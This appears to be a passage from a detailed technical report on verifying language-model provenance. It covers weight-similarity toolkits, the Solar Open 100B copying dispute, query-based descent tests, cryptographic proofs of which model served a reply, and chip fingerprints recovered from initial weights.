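SeedPrint got all four right. On code, REEF scored the unrelated model slightly higher than the real descendant. Li and colleagues counted the direct comparison's score of 0.585 as an error, but it is nearly twice the unrelated model's 0.301, so a checker who knew the unrelated model's score would probably have recognized the relation.

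SeedPrint reportedly also works on models with seven billion weights at the fine-tuning stage, but the experiments that followed models from random starting weights to the end of training used much smaller ones. A match shows only a common starting point, because two teams that ran the same code with the same seed would begin with the same weights without either copying a trained model. Starting weights may also hold clues to the chips that generated them, which matters for claims about hardware.

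### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026, Cisco released Model Provenance Kit, a free, open-source program that compares two models directly or checks one model against a database of about 150 base models from more than 20 publishers. It runs on an ordinary processor but works only on models whose weights can be downloaded.

The first stage of Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* reads only the configuration files. According to the kit's documentation, the program checks for an identical architecture, then for the same family with matching dimensions. If either check succeeds, it stops and reports a "Confirmed Match". Otherwise, a second stage computes five signals from the weights.

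| Signal | How the kit computes it | Why it should survive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | Compares how similar selected tokens' embeddings are to one another in each model | The pattern is particular to a training run |
| Embedding norm distribution | Compares histograms of the lengths of the embeddings | Lengths reflect word frequencies learned in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | Takes the cosine similarity of the weights in the normalization layers, which rescale numbers between steps | These small layers change little |
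| Layer energy profile | Measures the overall size of each layer's weights and correlates the two curves | Separate training runs give different curves |
| Weight-value cosine | Compares weights in a sample of corresponding layers | Separately trained weights are nearly uncorrelated |

Cisco's announcement describes the last signal as a direct comparison of weight values, but the documentation describes it as comparing statistical summaries of each layer. The program takes a weighted average of the five signals, leaving out any it can't compute, for example when two models have different numbers of layers. It also compares tokenizers, but shows that result only for information because of cases like StableLM and Pythia.

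Cisco tested the kit on 111 pairs of models, 55 related and 56 unrelated, and counted pairs that scored above 0.70 as related. The kit was 96.4% accurate, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*. It matched every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized model to its base model, even when a different organisation had released the model under a new name. It also correctly classified all the unrelated pairs that shared a tokenizer, and it distinguished OpenLLaMA from Llama 2.

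It got four pairs wrong. Cisco doesn't name them but says all four involved extreme changes, such as distilling a model from 12 layers to 4 while halving its width, or rebuilding a model's vocabulary for further training in a specialised field. Cisco attributes these errors to the limits of comparing weights in pairs.

That explanation fits the three missed relations, but the fourth error was a false alarm, in which the kit linked two models that Cisco had classed as unrelated. Help Net Security gives a recall of 94.6%, which means the kit found 52 of the 55 related pairs, and a precision of 98.1%, which means 52 of the 53 relations it reported were real. A false alarm is the error that matters most to a firm accused of copying. One in 56 unrelated pairs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

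The figures probably also overstate performance somewhat, because Cisco set the weight of each signal according to how well it separated related from unrelated pairs in the same 111-pair benchmark, and so did not test the method on new models. Cisco's list of hard cases in the benchmark does not mention deliberately disguised weights.

The first stage is the weakest part of the design. An architectural match alone produces the kit's strongest verdict, although Cisco points out that a configuration file cannot show whether someone copied a model's weights or trained them independently. If another lab trained its own model with Heron-8B's exact configuration, the kit would, by its documented rules, wrongly confirm that the two models are related. OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 presumably avoided a false match because their configurations differ in some detail. A user who gets a "Confirmed Match" should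 check whether it came from comparing the weights.

The program's output labels also differ from the test. It labels a score of 0.65 or below "Not Matched" and a score above 0.75 a "High-Confidence Match", so the 0.70 threshold falls in the middle of the "Weak Match" band. In scan mode, the program first discards database models that are much larger or smaller than the suspect, so it would never compare a seven-billion-weight model with the 70-billion-weight model it was cut down from.

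On the Hugging Face page for the kit's database, Cisco calls the scores "statistical evidence, not ground truth" and warns users not to treat them as legal proof or use them to declare a model a copy without independent checks. By then, a Korean company had already faced an accusation that its model was a copy.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

Upstage, a South Korean company, was one of five teams in a government project to build national AI models. The project required teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, head of the start-up Sionic AI, publicly claimed that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm (normalization layer) weights.

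Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul, also streamed on YouTube. Digital Today reported that Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government. This was stronger evidence than a denial, because checkpoints from throughout a run let a checker follow the weights from their random start to the finished model. A company that had started with GLM's weights would have had to fabricate a convincing early history.

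Kim was right that the normalization weights of separately trained models naturally have a high cosine similarity. He also pointed out that these weights make up only about 0.0004% of Solar Open. That figure is consistent with *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), which gives 48 layers of width 4,096. With the usual two normalization steps per layer and one at the end, the model would have about 397,000 normalization weights out of 102.6 billion. But he concluded that the other 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models, which does not follow, because finding out whether those weights differ requires comparing them.

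He also argued that the two tokenizers shared only about 80,000 entries, or 41% of Solar Open's 196,000, while tokenizers of the same family usually share over 70%. The percentage depends on which vocabulary is used as the base, since the same 80,000 entries are 53% of GLM's vocabulary of about 150,000. Neither the tokenizer nor the architecture is enough to determine where the weights came from. Upstage says in its technical report that it kept the arrangement of Solar Open's experts, sub-networks that each handle part of the input, close to those of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.5.

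Ko apologised on 3 January for the suddenness of the allegation. He said that he had gone public quickly, before further checks, because the model was a matter of national discussion. Asia Business Daily does not quote him retracting the technical claim.

Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* later re-examined the cosine similarity between the LayerNorm weights of Solar Open and GLM, which it gives as 0.99 in the original analysis. Normalization weights usually stay positive and close together even after training, so their shared average can dominate the cosine similarity. Once Sionic AI removed the averages, the correlation between Solar Open and GLM fell to about 0.01. GLM and INTELLECT, which another company had built from GLM, still scored about 1.0, and a comparison with Microsoft's unrelated Phi gave about 0.02. Sionic AI concluded that comparing LayerNorm weights alone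 cannot establish whether one model derives from another.

Four invented normalization weights from each of two models are enough to reproduce the original mistake:

a = (1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2)
b = (0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.1)

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.99 + 0.90 + 1.20 + 1.32 = 4.41. The squared entries of each list add up to 4.46, so the cosine similarity is 4.41 / 4.46 = 0.989, which makes the lists look nearly identical.

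Both lists have an average of 1.05. Subtracting it leaves

a′ = (0.05, −0.15, −0.05, 0.15)
b′ = (−0.15, −0.05, 0.15, 0.05)

and the products now add up to −0.0075 + 0.0075 − 0.0075 + 0.0075 = 0. The correlation, which is the cosine similarity after subtracting the averages, is zero. Knowing which entries of a are above average tells you nothing about b. The whole of the 4.41 came from the averages, since 4 × 1.05² = 4.41.

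Two unrelated lists with the same average m and the same spread s have a cosine similarity of about m² / (m² + s²). Unrelated weights that vary by 18% around a positive average would therefore score 0.968, the figure in the original accusation. The large matrices that hold most of a model's weights don't have this problem, because their entries are roughly centred on zero.

Subtracting the average corrects the calculation, but the normalization layers are still a tiny part of the model, and someone who had copied GLM could easily reset and retrain them. So neither a correlation near zero in those layers nor the 0.968 figure settles whether a model was copied. The case for Solar Open's independence rests more on the training records.

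### Comparing with unrelated models

A similarity score means little unless the checker knows how unrelated models score on the same measure. Sionic AI reached the same conclusion in its second analysis. If it had compared GLM's normalization weights with those of a few unrelated models before 1 January, the accusation would probably never have appeared.

Unrelated models' scores vary widely depending on what the checker compares. Whole sets of weights from models the size of LLaMA-7B scored about 0.01, but the small models that Li and colleagues trained from different seeds scored about 0.3 on the same measure. Normalization weights from unrelated models can score above 0.95. A threshold that suits one of these cases would give wrong answers in the others.

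To test Pellworth's claim, an analyst would compare Heron-8B with models of the same architecture and size that other labs trained separately, and with models known to descend from it, preferably quantized ones like Pellworth's. If the unrelated models score between 0.00 and 0.02, the known descendants between 0.98 and 1.00, and Heron-Tenancy 0.996, then Heron-Tenancy clearly belongs with the descendants. If the two groups' scores overlap, the measure is unsuitable and the analyst needs another.

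The number of unrelated pairs tested limits how low a false-match rate the analyst can establish. Zeng and colleagues compared 28 separately trained models with one another, which gives 378 pairs. Even if none of those pairs had scored high, the result would only have supported a false-match rate below about 1 in 125. That support would be somewhat weaker than 378 independent pairs would give, because the same 28 models appear repeatedly. How much a match should count also depends on how common real descent is among the models a company checks.

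## Identifying a model that can only be queried

A customer of Pellworth's web service has query-only access, so they can send questions and read the answers but have no weights to compare. They can still test two of Pellworth's claims, namely that its model descends from Heron-8B and that the service answers with Heron-Tenancy-8B-Q4, version 1.2.

A test for descent looks for a resemblance that survives fine-tuning and quantization. That resemblance isn't enough to show that a service runs the advertised model, because a substitute can have the same ancestry. A test of the service therefore has to detect differences between the served model and the advertised one.

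### Testing descent by comparing answers

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's predictions only moderately, so a descendant tends to agree with its parent more often than with other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used this to build a test that needs no weights, training data or cooperation. Their example is a start-up that fine-tunes another company's model, sells access to it and claims to have trained it from scratch, which lets it avoid the terms of the original licence.

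The tester draws short prompts at random and avoids any with a predictable ending. "To be or not to" is useless because almost every model continues with "be". It sends the same prompts to the suspect model, the supposed parent and several control models, and records only the first token of each answer. If a model answers with some randomness, the tester repeats the prompt and takes the most frequent token. The similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match:

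μ = (prompts with the same first token) / T

where T is the number of prompts.

No fixed agreement rate μ shows that the suspect descends from the supposed parent, because heavier fine-tuning leaves less agreement and unrelated models also agree on many prompts. The tester therefore uses control models as a baseline. These are similar to the supposed parent in domain and purpose, but the suspect doesn't descend from them. For each control, the tester checks whether the suspect agrees with the supposed parent significantly more often than with that control, and reports descent only if every comparison is significant.

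Suppose an analyst sends 1,000 prompts to Pellworth's service, to Heron-8B and to three controls.

| Model compared with the service | Matching first tokens |
|---|---|
| Heron-8B | 620 |
| Control A | 440 |
| Control B | 410 |
| Control C | 385 |

The gap between 620 and 440 is about eight standard errors, too large to plausibly be luck. With only 50 prompts and the same rates, the counts would be 31 and 22, and a gap that large would occur by luck about 3% of the time. That is below the usual 5% limit, but an analyst who makes several comparisons is more likely to get a lucky result in at least one of them, so each comparison needs a stricter limit. The simplest correction divides the limit by the number of comparisons. Here that would lower it to 1.7%, so the analyst would need more than 50 prompts.

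Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two collections with over 600 models from Hugging Face, each with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the relations it reported were real (its precision), and it found 80% to 90% of the real ones (its recall). Heron-8B is twice the size of the largest model they tested.

The precision would be lower in a search where most models are unrelated to the supposed parent. If half of the tested pairs were related, the precision and recall imply that the tester wrongly flags about 5% to 9% of unrelated pairs. If an analyst screened a hundred services and five used the supposed parent, the tester would correctly flag four or five and wrongly flag four to nine. A positive result would justify asking for the weights or the training records, but on its own it would be a poor basis for a lawsuit.

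The ways of disguising weights described earlier, such as reordering a layer's units, don't defeat this test, since they leave the model's answers unchanged. The test is vulnerable to changes that alter the answers. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that whoever modified the model didn't know about the test, and they note that someone who did could add noise to the outputs. Extensive retraining can also weaken the resemblance. The result also depends on the choice of controls. If they are much weaker than the supposed parent, or trained on very different text, even an unrelated model may seem unusually close to the parent.

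Distillation is a harder problem because a student trained on Heron-8B's answers will often agree with Heron-8B without descending from it. Someone who can only query the student can't tell whether its developer copied Heron-8B's weights or trained on its answers. As with weight comparisons, a high agreement score doesn't show which model came first.

### Searching for several ancestors

The tester examines one supposed parent at a time, but many models have several ancestors, because someone fine-tuned an already fine-tuned model or merged several models. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* describes a procedure called the Model Provenance Set, which takes a list of candidates and returns the ones that appear to be ancestors. If model B was derived from A, C from B, and D from C, the correct result for D is A, B and C.

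The procedure sends the same prompts to the target and to all the candidates and measures how far each candidate is from the target. In one version, the distance is the share of prompts on which the next tokens differ, and in another it reflects how much the meanings of the responses differ. Each candidate then gets a score:

t = (its average distance − the average distance of all candidates) / spread

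The spread is an estimate of how much that difference varies from prompt to prompt. A strongly negative score means the candidate is unusually close to the target.

To find out how low a score can fall by chance, the procedure shuffles the distances among the candidates 1,000 times, separately for each prompt, and recomputes the lowest score each time. If at most 5% of the shuffles give a score as low as the real one, it adds the closest candidate to the result and starts again with the others. It stops when it can no longer distinguish the remaining candidates by their distance.

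The paper proves that, as the number of prompts grows,

Pr(M\* ⊆ M̂) ≥ 1 − α

where M\* is the set of true ancestors, M̂ is the set that the procedure returns, and α is the error rate the analyst chose, such as 0.05. The stated conditions are mild. The analyst has to draw the prompts independently, the distances must not take extreme values, and no two equally distant candidates may give identical outputs.

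α limits only the chance of missing an ancestor. A procedure that returned every candidate would also satisfy the guarantee, so it doesn't protect a developer against a false accusation. A separate theorem covers that case. Under it, the result will almost certainly be exactly right if every ancestor is closer to the target than every unrelated model by some margin δ. The number of prompts needed grows as 1/δ², so halving the margin quadruples it.

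The guarantee against missing an ancestor seems to need a similar assumption, although the theorem doesn't list one. If a developer retrained a model until it was as far from its parent as from unrelated models, the procedure couldn't distinguish the parent from them. The stopping rule also treats unrelated models as equally distant from the target, but models trained on similar text agree more often. With enough prompts, the shuffling test would detect those differences, and the procedure would start adding unrelated models to the result.

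In the paper's experiments this did little harm. The benchmark had 455 models with between 135 million and 3 billion weights. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the procedure found both in 96% of cases and returned 2.1 models on average. But the experimenters took the true relations from links declared on Hugging Face, so the reference answers were themselves declared evidence. They also made sure that every true ancestor was on the candidate list. An investigator can't be sure of that, and if Heron-8B isn't on the list, the procedure can't return it.

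### Asking a model for its name

Asking the service which model it is gives only weak evidence, whether or not the answer matches the advertised name. A language model produces a name that its training text or the provider's hidden instructions made likely, rather than looking it up in a record of its training. Pellworth could start every conversation with an instruction to answer as Heron-Tenancy, and almost any model would follow it.

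A wrong name can have several causes too. Suppose a service advertised as Heron-Tenancy calls itself Claude. It may be forwarding questions to the real Claude, or a hidden instruction may have supplied the name. Its developer may have trained the model on Claude's answers, some of which included the name. The model may also have picked up the name from conversations that people posted online, possibly without anyone at Pellworth intending it. None of these explanations involves copying Claude's weights, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

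A dishonest provider is sure to expect users to ask the model its name, but can't predict the hundreds of prompts used in the descent tests. A surprising name is still a useful hint about which models to include in such a test.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

Providers can save money on a service in many ways without changing its name. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposal by an independent researcher, lists the common ones: serving a smaller or older model, lowering the precision of the weights, skipping layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, shortening the model's reasoning, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. Song thinks none of these can be detected from the visible text alone if the provider does it rarely enough.

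A customer has the best chance of detecting a substitution when the weights are public. Pellworth publishes its files, so a customer can download them, verify the signature, run the model locally and send the same prompts to the local copy and the service. With randomness turned off, the two should nearly always give the same first token if the service runs the published model. Comparing whole replies would exaggerate any difference, because one different token can change everything after it.

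Running a model at lower precision sometimes changes its most likely next token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, compared a 16-bit copy of Qwen2.5-32B with two common 8-bit versions at about 297,000 positions in Wikipedia text. The most likely next token matched the 16-bit copy's at 95.5% of positions for one 8-bit version and 93.9% for the other. A service that secretly ran an 8-bit version would therefore give a different most likely next token from a 16-bit reference on roughly one prompt in twenty.

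An honest service's outputs will also occasionally differ from the reference's because of rounding. Suppose the customer has run the reference on two kinds of hardware and found that honest copies disagree on 1% of prompts, and that the suspected substitute would disagree on 5%. With 400 prompts, the customer would expect 4 mismatches from an honest service and 20 from the substitute. If the customer raises an alarm at more than 10 mismatches, they will wrongly flag an honest service about 0.3% of the time and miss the substitute about 1% of the time.

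A provider can make substitution much harder to detect by sending only some requests to the cheaper version. If it sends one in ten, the mismatch rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. The customer would need about 16,000 prompts to tell those two rates apart with a 1% chance of error in each direction.

When a service's answers vary randomly and the customer can't turn that off, the customer has to compare distributions of answers. One way is to ask the service and the reference the same question 100 times each. Suppose the reference answers "yes" 60 times and the service 40 times. The customer can pool the 200 answers, split them at random into two groups of 100, record the difference in the number of "yes" answers, and repeat this many times. Fewer than 1% of the splits give a difference of 20 or more, so the service and the reference probably aren't running the same system. The same method works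 for longer texts if the customer can measure how different two sets of texts are.

The service and the reference copy can behave differently even if their weights are the same, because Pellworth may put hidden instructions in front of each question, format conversations with another template or filter the answers. The customer would have to reproduce those steps or ask Pellworth to turn them off for the test. Matching answers can also mislead, since a provider that recognises test prompts can send them to the genuine model.

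Customers have no reference copy of a closed model such as Claude or GPT. They can save the service's answers to a set of prompts on the day they approve it, then repeat the prompts later. A change in the answers shows that the provider altered something, but not whether the original model was the advertised one.

Some methods compare the model's internal values as well as its answers. In TOPLOC, for example, the provider sends hashed features of the model's activations, and a checker recomputes them approximately. Song points out that such methods work only if the checker has the weights, the full input text and the random seed used to sample the tokens. A customer of a closed service doesn't have these.

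### How FlashProve connects an answer to a set of weights

A provider can give customers a cryptographic proof of which model it ran without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) presented a prototype, FlashProve, which its Frontier Red Team built with researchers from several universities and companies. Anthropic says customers today can't detect, for example, a routing service that secretly swaps in a cheaper model or an attacker who changes the text on its way to them.

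The provider first publishes a commitment, a value calculated from the weights that fixes them without revealing them. For each request, it runs the model and generates a proof that the committed weights produce this output from this prompt. The proof is a zkSNARK, which is short, quick to check and designed to reveal nothing else about the weights. The customer runs a checking program on the prompt, output, commitment and proof. The program needs neither the weights nor a graphics card, and it rejects the proof if the output doesn't follow from the committed weights.

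It may seem odd that checking a calculation can cost far less than repeating it. Matrix multiplication, the bulk of a language model's work, gives a simple example. Suppose a provider claims that AB = C, where

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 50)

and semicolons separate the rows. Instead of multiplying A by B, the checker picks random numbers r = (1, 10) and compares two much cheaper products. Multiplying B by r gives (65, 87), and multiplying A by that gives (239, 543). Multiplying C by r gives (239, 543) as well, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the last product would have been (239, 553), and the check would have failed. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, each check takes about 50 million multiplications, while the ordinary method of multiplying the matrices takes about 69 billion.

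A provider who knew r in advance could construct a false C that passed the check. Proof systems therefore make the provider commit to its calculation before it learns the random numbers, which are usually derived from a hash of that commitment. The checker in this example also needs to see A and B. Systems such as FlashProve hide A and B with further layers of encoding and hashing, so that the customer checks a few random positions in the encoded data.

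Anthropic tested FlashProve on a 4-bit copy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 16 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. The costs below come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes once, valid for roughly 16 million requests |
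| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics card |
| Downloading | 6.5 MB for the commitment, 18.78 MB for each proof |
| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |

At that speed, a proof for a 1,024-token request takes about nine seconds of the card's time. Anthropic compared this with vLLM, a widely used serving program, reading the same prompts on eight H100s. The proofs took about 72 times as much time per graphics card across all runs and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Models usually take longer to write a token than to read one, so the multiple would be lower for a complete request with a long reply.

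According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic reports that an earlier proof system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve would take about nine seconds. Anthropic also mentions Attestable, a company that reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code.

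Anthropic proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs. It released a slow checker written in Lean, which accepts only statements that the security theorem covers, and a fast checker written in C++, which agreed with the Lean checker on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that produces the proofs isn't formally verified. A fault in that program shouldn't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could leak information about the weights. The time a proof takes to produce could also leak information about them, and this version doesn't address that risk.

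### Why an honest service can fail the check

FlashProve proves a calculation in whole numbers, while ordinary services use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits. Floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, so adding 0.4 twice still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Graphics cards add thousands of numbers in an order that varies with the software and with how many requests they process together. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then change.

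A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, so FlashProve replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. Solberg reports that this version's most likely next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of a mismatch, a reply of 100 tokens would match throughout less than once in a thousand times. Consistent with this, Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point serving matched the integer model's top choice at every position. A check that required a match at every position would have rejected all of these replies, even though they came from the right model.

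A provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model itself, if customers accept the loss of quality. Solberg measured that loss for Sable, a rival system that also uses an integer model. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B correctly answered 81.8% of the questions in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0%, compared with 88.6% for the 16-bit model. The usual 8-bit versions lost at most 0.4 percentage points on either test. Solberg notes that FlashProve's developers ran no such tests on their integer model.

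FlashProve also offers a looser check, which accepts a reply if its tokens stay within set limits of the integer model's top choices. This would let many honest floating-point replies through, but it gives less assurance because text from another model can pass too. Ticong notes that passing doesn't establish how the text was generated. How much less compute a substitute model could use and still pass depends on the limits.

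By default, the system checks only the token that follows the text in the window, so the proof doesn't authenticate the rest of a reply. Anthropic also tried checking every token in a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. Neither setting checks whether the provider chose tokens at random in the promised way, and according to Solberg, a reply that the provider cut short passes as a shorter reply. The window holds at most 1,024 tokens, and many real conversations are much longer. The system hides the model's weights but not its architecture. It works only with mixture-of-experts models, so it wouldn't work with Heron-Tenancy if, like most models of its size, Heron-Tenancy isn't one.

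Sable's proofs cover whole replies, including random choices and the point where the reply stops, in contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving 4,096 tokens with Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents. The proof was 135 MiB and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core. However, each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model.

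Song tries to avoid the integer model. FlashProve-Next records the numbers that an ordinary floating-point service produces, and a proof checks randomly chosen steps, allowing a small rounding error in each. Each step starts from the recorded numbers, so rounding errors don't accumulate. At the default threshold, the system is meant to catch a provider that got at least half of the work wrong. A random check would miss such a provider at most half of the time, so 105 checks would all miss with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, small enough to withstand 2⁶⁴ attempts.

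But Song acknowledges that at that setting a provider could skip almost half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and requires about 6.6 times as much computation. The prototype is also much less mature than FlashProve. A complete proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion weights, took about 450 seconds on a graphics card, and Song has not yet demonstrated the full system on a model as large as those companies usually sell.

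### What the commitment identifies

A valid proof ties an output to a commitment, but the customer still has to learn from someone else which model the commitment belongs to. If Pellworth calculates a commitment from a cheaper model's weights and publishes it as the commitment for Heron-Tenancy, every proof will verify even though every answer comes from the cheaper model. This is the same weakness as accepting a signature without checking the signer's name. Ticong warns that customers must get the commitment from a trusted party other than the service they are checking.

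With open weights, the customer may not need a trusted party for this step. Sable's commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, and anyone with the published files can recompute it. A customer could verify Pellworth's signature on the files, compute the commitment from them and check the service's proofs against it. That would connect the service to the signed release, provided the conversion to Sable's integer format is reproducible. Solberg describes the conversion as a fixed program that always gives the same result.

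FlashProve hides the weights in its commitment, so an outsider can't recompute it, and someone with access to the weights has to vouch that the commitment matches the model. An outside evaluator could do this by testing a model before release and publishing the commitment with the results. Customers could then check that later answers come from the model the evaluator tested. Anthropic proposes this use, along with detecting a compromised server, showing that a safety analysis used a particular model, and helping regulators who require companies to serve only approved models. FlashProve isn't ready for any of these uses. Its repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic hasn't announced plans to add it to its commercial Claude services.

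Even a trustworthy commitment does not show how the weights were made. If Pellworth had started from a copy of Heron-8B that a stranger had altered to include a backdoor, the proofs would show that the service correctly runs the backdoored model. A proof about training would have to cover the data and every update to the weights, which takes far more computation than one reply.

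## Checking claims about training data, process and chips

Pellworth says it trained the model on 60,000 questions and answers about tenancy law, used no client files and ran the job on eight rented graphics processors. Training finished before anyone downloaded the model, so a checker has to work from traces in the weights or from records that Pellworth kept at the time.

Many developers don't name the chips they train on. For Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026), analysts searched the model cards, GitHub pages and papers of the 4,000 most-downloaded models as of early May 2026. Zhipu AI was the only notable laboratory whose documents mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Many reports have said DeepSeek also trains on Ascend chips, but its model cards and technical reports don't mention this.

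### How starting weights can reveal a chip

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a small nonprofit research group, published evidence that four Chinese developers had used NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which exporters may send to China only with a US licence. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, relies entirely on weights that the developers had published.

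Training starts from random numbers. PyTorch, the usual framework for training models, produces them with a generator called Philox, which turns a starting number (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. To save time, PyTorch divides the work among the threads of a GPU. Each thread has its own sequence, and the threads take turns filling positions in the tensor. With three threads (a, b and c) or four (a to d), the first twelve positions look like this:

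```
3 threads:  a1 b1 c1 a2 b2 c2 a3 b3 c3 a4 b4 c4
4 threads:  a1 b1 c1 d1 a2 b2 c2 d2 a3 b3 c3 d3
```

The first three values agree and almost everything after them has moved, although the seed is the same.

The number of threads depends on the GPU's number of processor cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. Hopper chips have 132, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 have 152. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*, each core runs 2,048 threads when the tensor is large. A Hopper chip therefore runs 270,336 threads, a B200 or B300 runs 303,104, and a GB200 or GB300 runs 311,296, so the three layouts soon diverge.

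Training then changes nearly all of these values, but a few can stay the same. The model's embedding table has one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the model uses a row only when that token appears in the input. Developers often reserve tokens for later use, and some other tokens never occur in the training text. Nothing in the training text causes the program to adjust the rows for these tokens, so the published file can still hold the original random numbers.

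DePue's program tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. For each one, it computed what the surviving positions should contain and compared the result with the published weights. This was feasible because Philox can calculate the number at any place in a sequence without producing the earlier ones. He then tested the best candidates on weights that the search had not used.

Weights that training has changed can help too, if they still correlate slightly with their starting values. Over a million weights, chance alone typically gives a correlation of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.05 would be 50 standard deviations from zero, even though it would look negligible on a chart.

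With so many combinations, some will match well by luck. Unemployment Labs expects the best accidental match to reach about 8 sigma, which is cautious, since the largest of six trillion independent draws from a bell curve is usually a little above 7. The strongest evidence for each of the six Blackwell-type models is between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest test in the report reaches 20.

### The evidence for Blackwell

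| Developer | Latest model with a 132-core match | Later models with a Blackwell match |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash, 148 cores, and V4-Pro, 152 cores (both April 2026) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) and K3.1-Pro (November 2026), 152 cores |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) | MiniMax-M3 (June 2026), 148 cores |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash (October 2026), 152 cores |

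The six Blackwell matches probably come from fewer than six training runs, because Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and may be K3 with further training. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. He found no NVIDIA pattern in LongCat-2.0, which Meituan says it trained on other chips.

DeepSeek's models provided the cleanest test because V3 and V4-Flash share a seed, so only the layout differs. Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, describes how DePue ran unmodified PyTorch on a Hopper H100 and a Blackwell B300. The H100 reproduced V3's surviving values but the B300 did not, and the result was reversed for V4-Flash. Changing the seed by one destroyed both matches. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian technology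 site iXBT, reports that the H100 matched all 57,344 of V3's surviving values. It also reports that the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows in V4-Flash bit for bit, that 16 more correlated strongly, and that training had partly changed the other eight.

DePue also rented a GB200, which reproduced all 13 surviving rows he tested in Kimi K3. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, describes this match as a very high correlation, a weaker claim than bit-for-bit equality. DePue did not test the other four models on physical chips.

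DePue tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it matched the disclosed hardware every time. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. It is also weaker evidence if few of the 24 used Blackwell, since a method that called every model Hopper would do well on a mostly Hopper list. One model that did use Blackwell is NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose technical report lists the GB200 for part of its training. The method correctly found 152 cores for it.

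Few outsiders have checked the work. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic independently confirmed the results, but he doesn't name them. Soha cites a 14 November analysis which found that the public code covered five sets of weights but not V4-Pro or K3.1-Pro, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical GPUs. Kasanmascheff reports that DePue offers reviewers the scripts and test outputs on request.

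### What the fingerprint leaves open

AMD's MI300X chip can produce the same arrangement of numbers as a Blackwell chip. The MI300X normally has 304 compute units, but DePue got this result by running one with only 148 or 152 of them active. He could rule AMD out for V4-Flash because AMD and NVIDIA chips round slightly differently. Among 377 surviving values for which the two chips give different results, 363 matched NVIDIA's, none matched AMD's, and 14 matched neither. For the other five models he considers AMD very unlikely, since someone would have had to configure a whole cluster in the same unusual way. The MI300X also needs a US licence for export to China, so the possibility that AMD chips were used matters more for identifying the maker than for the dispute about exports.

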